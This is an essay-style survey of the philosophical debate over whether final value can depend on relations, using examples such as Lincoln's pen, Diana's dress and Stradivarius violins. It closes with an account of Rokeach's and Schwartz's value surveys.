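### Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress

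In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) argued that a thing's final value, which he called "intrinsic value", may rest partly on its relations. He gave the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that declared enslaved people in the rebelling states free. In a passage that Tucker quotes, Kagan suggests that someone could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of its history, and that destroying it would make the world poorer.

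The relation that gives the pen its value is causal, since Lincoln signed with this pen. Kagan thinks that without this history it would probably have no final value. Few people would think an identical pen used only to sign grocery bills was worth keeping in a museum.

The pen was once a means to something very good, but its owner need not treat it as a means now. Suppose a museum uses the pen to attract and educate visitors, and a thief replaces it with a perfect replica. Only the curator finds out. Visitors learn as much as before, and ticket sales do not fall. If the curator still wants the original back, she wants something that the replica cannot supply, however well it serves the museum's purposes.

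A sceptic will say that people value Lincoln's pen only as a means to a link with him. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer this objection with the example of a dress that people value just because it belonged to Diana, Princess of Wales, so that its value depends on her having owned it. They grant that a wish for some connection with Diana may partly cause people to value the dress, but the cause of an attitude can differ from its content. Loneliness may lead a man to befriend his neighbour, and he may still care about the neighbour without regarding him as a cure for loneliness. Likewise, an admirer of Diana can value the dress for its own sake.

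This reply shows only that the admirer need not value the dress as a means. A collector who would happily exchange it for a letter that brought him closer to Diana seems to value it for the connection. The example supports conditionalism if some people instead value the dress for its own sake, and reasonably so. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen leave open whether this attitude is reasonable, because they are asking what kind of value the dress would have if it were.

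Michael Zimmerman, a defender of Moore's view, doubted that such attitudes are reasonable. Nobody thinks that a rare stamp's other relational properties, such as helping people to communicate, make it valuable for its own sake, so he asked why its rarity should. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry, but point out that the same question applies to intrinsic properties. Only some of a thing's intrinsic properties make it valuable for its own sake, and it takes a theory of what is good to explain which ones do.

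### Rarity and wild nature

Environmental philosophers often argue that nature has value apart from its usefulness to people. Arne Naess, for example, wrote that the well-being of non-human life "has value in itself". O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, distinguished several meanings of such claims. In Morito's summary, philosophers use "intrinsic value" for non-instrumental value, for value that a thing has solely because of its non-relational properties, and for value that does not depend on anyone's valuing the thing.

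Conservationists have good reason to keep these meanings apart, because many of the features they care about are relational. A wilderness is a place that people have left alone, and a species is rare only in comparison with others. O'Neill's examples support the following argument:

1. People value some places for being untouched by humans and some species for being rare.
2. Being untouched and being rare are relations to other things.
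3. Some people value the places and species in this way without regarding them as means to anything else.
4. If they are right to do so, non-instrumental value can depend on relations.

The third step is the easiest to doubt, since a wilderness offers hikers solitude and biologists a place to study. *A Distinction in Value* answers that we would still value a wild area even if we could never visit it. Someone who gives money to protect an Antarctic valley that nobody will ever enter is not doing so in order to visit it.

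The third meaning of "intrinsic" is also separate from the other two. A person may believe that nothing would be valuable in a world without valuers and still value the valley for its own sake. Human attitudes, like the chess conventions, could explain why untouched places are valuable without being what is good about them.

Green concluded from Korsgaard's argument that environmental ethicists may have been too quick to infer that wilderness has intrinsic value from the fact that people value it as an end. This need not weaken their case for protecting it, because to show that a wetland is more than a resource, a conservationist does not have to show that it would be good in an otherwise empty universe.

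Beardsley, who thought that all value is extrinsic, discussed the value of a rare stamp in 1965. He observed that the stamp does not owe its value to anything else that is valuable, but he denied that it is valuable for its own sake. He argued that the Post Office could take away its value by printing a few hundred million more copies, without altering the stamp itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this shows that the stamp's value is extrinsic, but that it shows the value is not final only if final value must be intrinsic, which conditionalists deny.

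### What it is fitting to cherish

Many conditionalists rely on Brentano's proposal, now called the fitting-attitude analysis, that a thing is good for its own sake when it is fitting to value it for its own sake. It helps them only if "valuing" covers more than trying to bring things about. People usually promote or prefer states of affairs, which are ways things are or could be, such as someone's being happy. A person who prefers an apple to an orange, for example, prefers eating the apple to eating the orange. If promoting and preferring were the only fitting responses to value, it would be natural to conclude that only states of affairs have final value, which would exclude objects such as a dress.

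But people also love, admire, respect and protect things. Marcia Baron, whom Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen follow here, held that different values call for different responses. We should produce as much as possible of some valuable things, but we honour others by not violating them. With this broader view of valuing, the argument for final value in objects is short:

1. A thing has final value if it is fitting to respond favourably to it for its own sake.
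2. Some favourable responses, such as cherishing, are directed at objects or people.
3. A relation, such as having belonged to Diana, can make it fitting to cherish an object.
4. So an object can have final value because of a relation.

An opponent could accept the first step and argue that cherishing a dress is just preferring that it exist undamaged. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that attitudes like this are too complex to reduce to preferences, and an example from Elizabeth Anderson supports them. The best way to express love for someone who is gravely ill may be to wish that he die quickly and mercifully, so loving a person does not always involve wanting him to go on existing. *Tropic of Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2003) uses the same account, on which to have value is to merit a response, to answer critics who wanted to replace the value of objects with the value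 of states of affairs.

Conditionalists disagree about whether there is reason to promote whatever has value as an end. Kagan holds that there is, and he thinks the continued existence of Lincoln's pen is good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen believe that people should preserve Diana's dress, but doubt that its existence makes the world better. On their view, it can be true that we should care for an object even if we never had any reason to want another one like it in the world.

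Krister Bykvist raised a problem for the analysis that does not depend on relations. If it is good that there are happy egrets, then presumably it is also good that there are happy egrets and nobody to welcome the fact. But nobody could welcome this second state of affairs while it obtained, because then there would be somebody to welcome the fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender of the analysis may have to limit it to attitudes that people can have toward things that are not real and that they do not believe are real. This would exclude taking pleasure in what is good, which many defenders want to count.

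### The demon's demand

The analysis seems to count too many things as valuable for their own sake, including a demon who threatens people into valuing him in that way. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, who had used the analysis to defend the example of Diana's dress, discussed the demon at length in 2004. Philosophers call this difficulty the wrong kind of reason problem.

Conditionalists hold that relations can make things valuable, so they cannot dismiss the threat as only a relation between the demon and his victims. They need another way to distinguish it from Diana's ownership of the dress.

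Philosophers usually separate reasons to have an attitude from reasons that make the attitude fitting. If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that the moon is made of cheese, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it, perhaps by hypnosis, but the offer is not evidence about the moon. The demon's threat likewise gives you a reason to make yourself admire him, perhaps by reading flattering accounts of his career, but it gives you nothing to admire in him. By contrast, a person who cherishes the dress finds it special because it was Diana's. Bribing her to cherish an ordinary dress would not make that dress special.

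This reply seems right about the demon, but it leaves "fitting" unexplained. The word can no longer mean "supported by good reasons", and if it means "deserved by the thing's value", the analysis is circular. Some philosophers respond by treating fittingness as a basic notion that can't be defined in other terms. Conditionalists can leave it unexplained if they give up the claim to have analysed value. Their argument about the dress requires only that a thing has final value if and only if it is fitting to value it for its own sake, whichever fact explains the other.

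### Useful things

Korsgaard treated usefulness only as a condition of the final value of "luxurious instruments" such as the enamelled frying pan. Kagan suggested that a thing's usefulness can itself be part of what gives it final value. One of his examples is Lincoln's pen, since any final value it has seems to come from the job it once did. Others include a capable racing car and a cook's skills.

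A cabinetmaker may value a very good chisel only because it cuts clean joints for cabinets that people will enjoy. The chisel's value then only reflects the value of the cabinets. If the cabinets are worthless, so is the chisel, and a machine that cuts equally clean joints would do just as well. Or she may prize the chisel itself for being so good at cutting. Her reason still concerns what the chisel can do, but she would still prize it if the cabinets failed to sell or if arthritis made her give up the trade.

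The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this distinction in general terms. Suppose A is a means to B. A's instrumental value is nonfinal if it is merely derived from B's value. It is final if A has value in its own right because it is a means to B, whatever B's value. On this view, "final" and "instrumental" are not opposites, although Korsgaard introduced them as a pair.

*A Distinction in Value* points out that the mink coat's final value could depend on its usefulness in two ways. It could depend on the coat's instrumental value, and so indirectly on how good it is to be warm, or only on the fact that makes the coat useful, that it keeps out the cold. The cabinetmaker who prizes her chisel for cutting well, whether or not anything she cuts is worth having, fits the second description.

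Rønnow-Rasmussen (2002), in *Instrumental value*, asked what people mean when they attribute instrumental value to something. Some philosophers think the object itself bears a value, while others think it is merely conducive to something else that does. On the second reading, an antibiotic has instrumental value because it leads to recovery, which is good, but the tablet has no value of its own. Rønnow-Rasmussen argued that if instrumental value is a kind of value, as the first reading implies, then it is a kind of extrinsic final value. The goodness of the recovery belongs to the recovery, so if the tablet also has value, it must be a further value that the tablet itself has because of what it leads to.

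This conclusion is hard to accept for every useful thing, because it implies that a thing loses its final value whenever someone finds a more direct way to get the same good result. The second reading therefore seems better for ordinary tools. Kagan's more cautious claim, that usefulness sometimes gives a thing final value, avoids the problem.

Tucker notes that Dale Dorsey's 2012 defence of conditionalism does not depend on particular examples. Dorsey analysed instrumental value as a disposition and denied that it must be extrinsic. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a chisel in a drawer is still disposed to cut. If the chisel's instrumental value consists in a disposition to help bring about good things, that value may in some circumstances depend only on how the chisel is made, and it would then be intrinsic. Anyone who identifies final value with intrinsic value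 would then have to say that the chisel is valuable as an end simply because it is a good means, and would lose the distinction between ends and means.

Followers of Moore can reply that he required exact duplicates to have the same intrinsic value even in universes with different causal laws. In some of those universes steel would not cut wood, so the chisel's instrumental value is still extrinsic by his definition. Dorsey's argument has force against those who define intrinsic properties less strictly and include a thing's dispositions among them.

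### Merely instrumental

If usefulness can give a thing final value, someone who values a thing for its usefulness may also value it for its own sake, and not merely as a means. The cabinetmaker might say "I love this chisel because it cuts so well" whether or not she values it for its own sake.

*The Mark of the Instrumental* (2009), a blog post, discusses Simon Keller's argument that personal relationships are merely instrumental. Keller observes that an unhappy relationship with no benefits seems to have no value, and that nobody seems to have reason to create relationships between happy hermits if nothing good would come of it. He also notes that we usually explain what is bad about a bad relationship by its effects, as when we tell a friend that it is making both of them miserable. The post replies that relationships need not be merely instrumental even if all this is true. If they were,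 they would be fungible, meaning that an equally beneficial substitute would do just as well, and a happily married man would not think this of an equally agreeable wife. His marriage might be worth having only because it makes the couple happy and still be worth caring about for its own sake.

Whether someone would accept a substitute for a thing is useful but not conclusive evidence about whether they value it for its own sake. *The Goodness of Means*, a paper on environmental policy, argues that things with instrumental value are not always substitutable. It may also matter whether no substitute exists or none would be acceptable. A hospital may have no replacement for a part in an old scanner, but the staff would welcome one. Some things that people value for their own sakes are also easy to replace. Pleasure is a standard example of final value, yet someone who skips dessert at lunch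 can make up for the lost pleasure at dinner.

### Uniqueness and irreplaceable value

Much of the early case for conditionalism appealed to unique things. Gwen Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* (2023), agrees that final value (which she calls "intrinsic") can depend on relations but denies that uniqueness adds to it. A toothbrush that a faulty machine has curled like a corkscrew is unique but not valuable for its own sake. Beardsley and Kagan had therefore claimed only that uniqueness increases the value of things that are already valuable.

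Bradford objects that even this weaker claim conflicts with a plausible principle. If something has final value, there is some reason to bring about more of that value, though other reasons may outweigh it. But it is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to bring about more uniqueness:

1. Printing more copies of a rare stamp makes the stamp less rare.
2. Making new kinds of unique object is worthwhile only if they are good in some other way, as original works of art may be.
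3. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive. Destroying all but one would make the last one unique, but the gain in uniqueness is no reason at all to do it.

A defender of uniqueness could say that the reason exists but is tiny, so the loss of 649 violins easily outweighs it. Bradford answers that we would then have only slightly more reason to protect the last Stradivarius than to protect any of the 650 today, when in fact we would have far more. Musicians now take these violins on aeroplanes and in taxis, and nobody would take such risks with the last one.

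Bradford thinks a thing's value is irreplaceable when it rests on properties that nothing else could ever acquire, which she calls "unreinstantiable". New objects can be red, but none can acquire the property of having belonged to the pianist Glenn Gould, because he is dead. Several objects can share an unreinstantiable property, as the dresses Diana wore and the pictures Monet painted do, but nobody can add to either group. If a demon destroyed the Sistine Chapel, new art might restore the total amount of value in the world, but there would still be reason to mourn what was lost.

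Almost everything has some property that nothing else can acquire, as a coin has its own history of scratches. Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, therefore counts such properties only if they are central to explaining why the thing is good. The particular specks of dust in a cloud contribute to the beauty of a sunset, but other specks would have done as well. The grime on an early nineteenth-century chair meets the requirement, because the chair has an elegant patina only if the dirt built up over generations of use. Bradford also avoids an endless list of basic goods. Being made in the Qin dynasty and being made in nineteenth-century Texas make an object good in the same way, by making it antique.

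Irreplaceable value has two dimensions on her account. Its amount depends on how good the thing is, so a Monet has more of it than a mediocre painting by Thomas Kinkade, although nobody could replace either. Its degree depends on how many things share the relevant property. Bradford suggests that the degree behaves roughly like

degree = 1/n,

where n is the number of such things left. Losing one of 650 violins raises the degree for each of the others by about 0.15 per cent, while losing one of the last two doubles it for the survivor. She offers the curve only to show the general shape, but it fits the thought that reasons for protection grow much faster as the last few examples disappear.

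Destroying the other violins would still raise the last one's degree of irreplaceable value. Bradford avoids the unwelcome conclusion by denying that a higher degree means a greater amount of value. She also holds that irreplaceable value gives us reasons to preserve things rather than to make more of them, because we cannot make more of it. This explains why we have no reason to increase the amount of value, since nobody can paint another Monet, but not why we have no reason to raise the degree, which someone could do by burning other Monets. Bradford admits that she has not fully explained why irreplaceable value calls for preservation.

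Her account fits Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress well, since no new pen can have signed the proclamation and no new dress can have been Diana's. But she is concerned with things that everyone has reason to preserve. A child's drawing may be irreplaceable to the parents yet give strangers no reason to keep it, except for the family's sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe the dress from the point of view of people who idolise Diana, which leaves open whether its value is personal in this way. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, doubts that irreplaceability distinguishes historical value. He thinks that historical objects matter because they offer us a connection with the past that we could not otherwise have, and that they would keep this value even if suitable replacements existed. Someone who doubts that the dress has final value could welcome the claim about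 connection, because an object that offers us a connection with the past seems to be a means to it.

Bradford does not extend her account to the value of persons as such. The irreplaceable value she describes varies in amount and depends on historical accidents, whereas people are supposed to matter equally and simply because they are persons. Philosophers usually explain this by citing features such as consciousness or rational autonomy, which any new person can also have. If persons are irreplaceable, the reason must be different from the one that makes a violin irreplaceable.

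## Attempts to trace final value back to intrinsic value

Followers of Moore can agree that Diana's dress matters because of who owned it and still hold that final value depends only on intrinsic properties, a view called "intrinsicalism". They say that the bearer of final value is a fact or state of affairs, such as the dress's having belonged to Diana, rather than the dress itself. Since Diana is part of that state, though not of the dress, the state's value can depend on its intrinsic properties alone.

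Ross concluded in 1930 that only facts can have ultimate value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies his view to Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan. On this view, any final value would belong to the fact that the pan plays a certain role in people's lives, and the pan itself would have extrinsic value because of its relation to that fact. Zimmerman defended intrinsicalism in *The Nature of Intrinsic Value* (2001). In *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman’s The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, Perrine shares his assumption that states of affairs are the primary bearers of final value, but allows that objects may have it too, only because of the value of states of affairs about them.

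### Translating a claim about the dress

The translation starts with an ordinary claim about an object and ends with a claim about a state:

1. The dress is good for its own sake because it belonged to Diana.
2. This claim mentions an object, the dress, and a feature that makes it good, having belonged to Diana. The feature is extrinsic, because an identical dress from the same workshop could lack it.
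3. The object and the feature together make up a state of affairs: the dress's having belonged to Diana.
4. The state consists of the dress, Diana and the relation of belonging. Nothing without these constituents could be that state, so they are intrinsic to it.
5. What the first claim really means is that this state is good for its own sake.
6. Any value the dress has is extrinsic, because it comes from the dress's place in the state.

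Moore required exactly similar things to have the same value. Diana's dress does not meet this requirement if a perfect replica is worth less. The state of the dress having belonged to Diana does meet it, because the replica never belonged to her, so there is no exactly similar state involving the replica that could be worth less.

In *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, a dissertation defending Moore's view, Tucker (2017) generalizes the translation. When people call an object good because of certain features, they often mean only that its having those features is good. The method also works on states that seem to owe their value to something outside them. Suppose that Linus and Sally's friendship is good only if it makes them happy. Tucker assigns the value to the wider state of their being friends and their friendship making them happy.

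An intrinsicalist needs this second use of the method because one can put states first, as Perrine does, without assuming that their value always depends on their intrinsic properties. Tucker argues that the value can't belong to both the friendship and the happy friendship, since this would count it twice. He finds it implausible that the friendship is good on condition that it is happy while the happy friendship is not good. The happy friendship also contains everything that explains its value.

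A philosopher can always add a missing condition to the state, so the method would work on almost any example, whether or not intrinsicalism is true. A successful translation therefore shows that intrinsicalism is consistent with people's judgements about the dress, but not that the value belonged to the state all along. Tucker admits there may be exceptions. For instance, the state of someone being the only person seems to depend on which other states obtain, and Tucker would replace it with a more complicated state that covers everyone who exists. The rarity of a stamp raises the same difficulty.

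### Which state is supposed to be good

In 1903 Moore wrote that to call a thing good is to say that its existence is good. On this view, the existence of Diana's dress is what is good. Derek Parfit objected that a thing's existence can be good when the thing is not, and that a thing can be good when its existence is not. The continued existence of some bad people may be good, and the continued existence of a good person who is dying slowly and painfully may be bad. Nor would the continued existence of good works of art be good if nobody could ever see them.

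Tucker thinks that Parfit's examples about people confuse moral character with intrinsic value, but he accepts the one about art. If a painting is good only when people see and appreciate it, its existence alone cannot account for its value. He adds that "the dress exists" does not mention anything that could make the state good, unless the existence of every object is good, so his own translation mentions the features that make the object good.

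In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider both versions. If the good state is the existence of the dress, it could be that the dress exists at all, or that it continues to exist now that someone has made it. Or perhaps its existence isn't good, but it would be bad if the dress ceased to exist, or if someone wilfully destroyed it. They doubt that there is one right answer.

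Their colleague Ingmar Persson suggested the other version, on which the good state is that the dress belonged to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen found this a strange thing to value. An admirer may treasure the dress because it belonged to Diana without thinking it good that she owned it. Persson's version also has trouble explaining why anyone should look after the dress. If someone burned it tomorrow, it would still be true that it had belonged to Diana, so the supposedly good state would remain. An intrinsicalist can add that the dress still exists, but must then explain again why its continued existence is good.

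### Whether the object or the state comes first

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's main objection is that the translation gets the order of explanation backwards. If the existence of an untouched wilderness is good, they say, this is because the wilderness is good. On their view, states about valuable objects derive any value they have from the objects. They cite Kant's claim that judging a thing beautiful does not commit anyone to thinking that its existence is valuable.

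It would help to know whether one state could explain all the reasons people have concerning an object. The museum may have reasons to keep moths away from the dress, to refuse to let a film crew cut it up, and to return it to its owner after an exhibition. A conditionalist can explain all of these by saying that the dress is worth caring about. An intrinsicalist could say instead that each outcome is good or bad separately, but would then have to explain why the reasons all concern the same dress. The conditionalist's explanation would lose its advantage if the intrinsicalist could find one good state that accounted for all the reasons and explain its value without mentioning the value of the dress.

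The two sides also disagree about whether attitudes such as cherishing an object are really preferences about states. This is doubtful, because someone may think Bartók's fourth quartet better than his third without preferring that the fourth exist, or that somebody play it or listen to it, rather than the third. Tucker reports that Zimmerman answered that only rational attitudes are evidence of underived value, that love is not rational, and that the ultimate objects of respect are states of affairs. Tucker accepts the first claim but rejects the other two. If even a follower of Moore thinks people can rationally love and respect particular things, the argument from attitudes favours the conditionalists.

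Intrinsicalists can still say that their theory is simpler. It is hard to add up the value in the world if dresses, people and states of affairs all have value of their own, and logicians have spent decades developing formal theories of what "it is good that" means. Giving value only to states also leaves out whatever is irrelevant. Following Zimmerman, Tucker uses the example of Charlie, who is good because he is kind and diligent. The state of his being kind and diligent includes only what makes him good, whereas Charlie himself has many other, irrelevant features.

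The risk of counting the same value twice, however, is no reason to prefer one bearer over another, because we can avoid it with either. Perrine does so by distinguishing basic from non-basic final value. A state's final value is basic if the final value of other states does not explain it. A family visit may have non-basic final value because it includes time with relatives, so we should not add the value of the visit to the value of that time. A conditionalist can likewise treat the value of the dress as basic and the value of its survival as derived.

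Conditionalists are divided about the translation. Kagan offers no reason to resist it and seems to think that it might succeed. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that if it did, there would be little point in arguing for final values that are not intrinsic. They also consider translating the value of objects into the value of tropes, which are particular instances of properties, such as the whiteness of this sheet of paper. They find this proposal attractive but conclude that it faces serious difficulties. Even if the elegance of a dress has final value, it does not follow that the dress has only the final value that comes from its elegance and other such features.

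### Tucker's objection to the standard examples

If the pen, the dress and the coat never had final value, there is none to trace back to intrinsic value. Tucker argued in 2016 that they never had it, because the examples fail by conditionalists' own accounts of final value. He found three such accounts. On the first, final value is value that does not derive from the value of anything else. On the second, it belongs to whatever it is fitting to care about for its own sake. On the third, it consists in contributing directly to the value of the world.

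His objection to the coat, that its final value would derive from the value of being warm, also applies to the pen, because the value of its role in emancipation derives from the value of emancipation. The dress requires another step, because Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say it is valuable just because it belonged to Diana. Tucker replies that its value must also depend on the value of her life and actions, since it would have been affected if she had been a villain. On the account that appeals to fitting attitudes, the argument is:

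1. If it is fitting to care about the dress, this is partly because it is fitting to care about Diana's life.
2. It is fitting to care about something for its own sake only if this is not because it is fitting to care about something else.
3. So it is not fitting to care about the dress for its own sake.

If final value consists in contributing directly to the value of the world, then on Tucker's view Diana's dress again lacks it, because the dress contributes only through the value of her life.

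The first step is hard for Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen to deny, since they wrote that the final value of such a thing "comes from the importance of another thing". The second step is much more doubtful. A woman may have reason to love her stepson partly because he is the child of the man she loves, but it seems she can still love the boy for his own sake. She does not look after the boy as a means to anything for her husband.

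Tucker considers relaxing the second step so that it excludes only things worth caring about solely because something else is worth caring about. He rejects this because it would let in ordinary tools. A knife is useful partly because of what people can do with it and partly because of its shape, so its value never depends solely on the value of something else. This is a good objection, but there seems to be a better way to distinguish the stepson from the knife. A cook cares about an ordinary knife for the sake of the meal, whereas the stepmother need not care about the boy for the sake of his father.

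It is also doubtful that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept the account on which final value can't derive from other value. In 1999 they described final values as those that are not simply conducive to or necessary for something else of value. They also mentioned Bengt Brülde's view that a whole can be valuable for its own sake even if its value derives from the value of its parts. Their claim about the dress is consistent with both their description and Brülde's view.

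Even if Tucker's argument works, it does not apply to every example. He admits that he cannot see how to extend it to O'Neill's untouched forest, since the importance of being untouched does not obviously come from the value of anything else. His alternative, that the famous objects have sentimental value, is more persuasive for the coat than for Lincoln's pen. Tucker says that the pen's value seems impartial only because so many people have strong feelings about Lincoln, but Kagan could reply that they have those feelings because Lincoln's achievement deserves them.

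### Three readings of "final value"

Kagan asked why value theorists should care more about value that depends on intrinsic properties than about value that depends on relations among seventeen things. In *From an Axiological Standpoint* (2019), Tucker replies that intrinsic value is still the basic concept of axiology, the theory of what is good. He says a basic concept should be important in its own right and help to define other kinds of value. He considers three possible meanings of "final value" and argues that none gives axiology a better starting point.

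Final value might mean non-instrumental value. But that definition would include the value of a medical test result as a sign of health, the value of a keepsake, and even being a good tennis player. Tucker thinks this mixture is too varied to be interesting. Defining instrumental value in terms of a concept that means "not instrumental" would also be circular.

If final value is value as an end, and an end is a goal, then only states of affairs can have final value. A person can aim to listen to Lucy or learn from her, but Tucker finds it unintelligible to say that Lucy herself is the goal. He argues that the final value of a state is always intrinsic, because anything the value depends on can be included in a wider state. On this reading, final value and intrinsic value are the same.

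Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had already conceded that objects are never ends in the sense of goals, and they preferred the phrase "for its own sake". A father whose goal is his daughter's happiness, for example, pursues it for her sake, but she is not his goal. David Velleman suggested that the end of an action is whatever a person acts for the sake of, which would make the daughter the father's end. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen were doubtful about that use of "end". A conditionalist does not need it, because the claim that the daughter matters for her own sake does not require her to be anyone's goal.

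Finally, "final value" might mean ultimate value, which does not derive from the value of anything else. Tucker allows for the sake of argument that objects can have ultimate value, but says that there are then two kinds of it. The ultimate value of states is intrinsic value as Moore understood it, and the appropriate response is to desire and promote those states. The ultimate value of objects need not be intrinsic, and the appropriate response is to love, respect or care for them.

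Tucker thinks the value of states is more important than the value of objects, because value theorists mainly want to compare lives, the outcomes of actions and whole possible worlds. He defines each of these as a combination of states of affairs. A life, for example, consists of all the states directly about one person. He also uses the value of states to define instrumental value as the intrinsic value of what a thing causes or prevents. He could not use the value of objects for this, because he thinks only events or states are causes and effects.

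Even if Tucker is right that lives and outcomes matter more than coats and pens, the argument from importance shows only that one kind of ultimate value has more important bearers, not that the general concept covering both kinds is less basic. Human beings matter more to us than voles, but that does not make "mammal" a less basic concept than "human being". Tucker's point about definition is stronger, since anyone weighing the consequences of an action needs a value that consequences can have.

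### Concrete states and abstract ones

The translation also raises the question of what a state of affairs is. Some philosophers take states to be abstract. On the definition that Tucker treats as orthodox, an abstract thing exists necessarily, has no location in space or time, and neither causes nor is caused by anything. On this view, the state of everyone's being happy would exist even though many people are miserable. Chisholm was willing to attribute value to states that do not obtain, whereas Ross attributed it only to facts.

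Tucker argues in *States of affairs and our connection with the good* (2024) that abstract states can't have intrinsic value, because good things such as lives, projects and outcomes are concrete. Abstract states can represent or model these things, but he thinks it is a mistake to confuse a good life with a model of one. He thinks only concrete states of affairs, or facts, have intrinsic value. Zimmerman had also taken states to be concrete.

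One argument for abstract states is that people choosing between two outcomes need to compare them, and at most one will ever be concrete. According to the encyclopedia, a defender of concrete states can answer that people are comparing how good each outcome would be if it came about.

Concrete states make the translation easier to believe. A curator who cares about Diana's dress cares about something in the actual world, and it would be strange to tell her that she really values an abstract item that would exist even if nobody had made the dress. Concrete states may also avoid the problem of the fire. The state of the dress being, at this moment, one that Diana once owned could end when the dress burns, so the curator has something to protect.

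But requiring value to belong to concrete things also weakens the case against objects as bearers of value. The dress exists contingently and hangs in a particular room, and most people would say that it can have effects, as when it makes an admirer cry. Tucker can deny that the dress itself causes the tears and say that the cause is an event, the admirer's seeing it. But this claim about causation does not explain why a thing must be a cause in order to be good. Appealing to concrete states also doesn't settle whether the value of the dress explains the value of its state or the reverse. The curator could still say that the present state of the dress matters because the dress does.

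### Bradley's two concepts

Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, argues that followers of Moore and followers of Kant use distinct concepts of intrinsic value. Mooreans attribute intrinsic value to states of affairs, such as someone's being pleased, while Kantians attribute it to concrete objects, such as people. If he is right, a Moorean who denies that people have intrinsic value does not contradict a Kantian who says they do, because they mean different things by the phrase.

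The Stanford Encyclopedia supports this with an argument about Kant. He held that all rational beings, including those without a good will, have a dignity "above all price", which suggests infinite value. If this were value of Moore's kind, a world with even one rational being would be infinitely good, and the actual world would seem to be the best possible one. Kant explicitly rejected that conclusion, so the encyclopedia suggests reading him as concerned with how we ought to behave towards rational beings.

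Anderson holds that Kantian respect does not vary in strength, so it makes no sense to ask how much of this value someone has. Tucker uses her view to answer the objection that people are at least as important as lives and outcomes. If the value of people has no degrees, he argues, it has little to do with axiology, which compares amounts of value. It also can't be the value that conditionalists give to the pen and the dress, since a person would then be worth no more than a pen.

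Tucker's last point makes it hard to place the dress in Bradley's scheme. Like a person, the dress is an object, and it seems to be something we should care for rather than produce more of. But the value of famous objects appears to come in degrees. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that if many of Napoleon's hats survive, each may be worth considerably less. A conditionalist who accepts Bradley's distinction therefore has to either allow Kantian value to vary in amount, at least for things other than people, or introduce a third concept for hats and dresses.

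Bradley's proposal would make part of the dispute about intrinsicalism verbal. Mooreans could be right that their kind of value belongs only to states and depends only on what those states are like, and conditionalists could also be right that people may properly care about an object for its own sake because of its history. They would still disagree about whether the dress deserves such care and whether that is why its survival is good.

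### What to call the value

Saying that intrinsic value depends on relations is a contradiction in Moore's usage, but a substantive claim if "intrinsic value" means the value a thing has for its own sake. Kagan proposed in 1998 that philosophers use the phrase in this broader sense, which would make his claim about Lincoln's pen a claim about intrinsic value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen did not want to extend the phrase that far. Perrine uses "intrinsic value" and "final value" interchangeably but prefers the latter, while Tucker follows Korsgaard in distinguishing the terms.

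The encyclopedia's 2025 revision concedes that "final value" is the more suitable term for the value a thing has for its own sake, since "intrinsic value" suggests a value that depends on intrinsic properties. But it says the weight of tradition makes it justifiable, and perhaps advisable, to keep the term "intrinsic value". Writers who keep it, the revision adds, should state explicitly that they are neither endorsing nor rejecting the view that such value depends on intrinsic properties alone.

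## How surveys and interviews separated ends from means before language models

Philosophers dispute whether people ought to value things like Diana's dress for their own sake. Since the 1960s, psychologists, market researchers and decision analysts have tried to find out what people actually value as ends. Some drew up separate lists of ends and means and had people rank the items. Others kept asking people for reasons until they could give no more.

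### Rokeach's two lists

The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach distinguished "terminal" from "instrumental" values. *The Meaning and Ranking of Values* (Homant, 1967) gives Rokeach's definition of having a value as having an enduring belief that some way of behaving, or some "end state of existence", is personally and socially preferable to the alternatives. Terminal values concern end states, such as freedom, equality or salvation, while instrumental values concern ways of behaving, such as politeness, honesty or obedience.

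Rokeach's Value Survey, presented in his 1973 book, lists 18 terminal values (ends) and 18 instrumental values (means). Respondents rank each list separately by how important the values are as guiding principles, according to the encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research*. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* (Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach, 1989) used national rankings of both lists from 1968 and 1971, and of the terminal values alone from 1974 and 1981.

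Rokeach's two lists separated states of the world from ways of behaving, not ends from means as their labels suggest. Many people tell the truth when they would gain by lying, and would say that they care about honesty for its own sake. For them honesty is an end, although it is on the instrumental list. The owner of a shipping line may want peace, a terminal value, mainly because wars disrupt trade. Respondents can't correct the labels, because they rank honesty only against the 17 other ways of behaving. A woman who ranks it first can show that she cares about it more than about obedience, but she can't show whether she values it for its own sake.

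According to Schwartz's *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), Rokeach recognised that people can treat any terminal value as a means to another.

### Schwartz's test of the division

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist in Jerusalem, tested the division with a new survey. He published results from 20 countries in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) and from 44 countries two years later. Each respondent rated 56 values as guiding principles, from −1 for a value they opposed to 7 for one of supreme importance. The first 30 were nouns, like Rokeach's terminal values, and the other 26 were adjectives, like his instrumental ones. Before rating each list, respondents picked the values on it that mattered most and least to them, which encouraged them to use the scale the same way both times. The larger study covered 25,863 people in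 97 samples, mostly of schoolteachers or university students.

Schwartz mapped the values for each sample. Two values appear close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too, and far apart if their ratings follow opposing patterns. If people responded differently to end states and ways of behaving, the nouns should have gathered in one part of the map and the adjectives in another.

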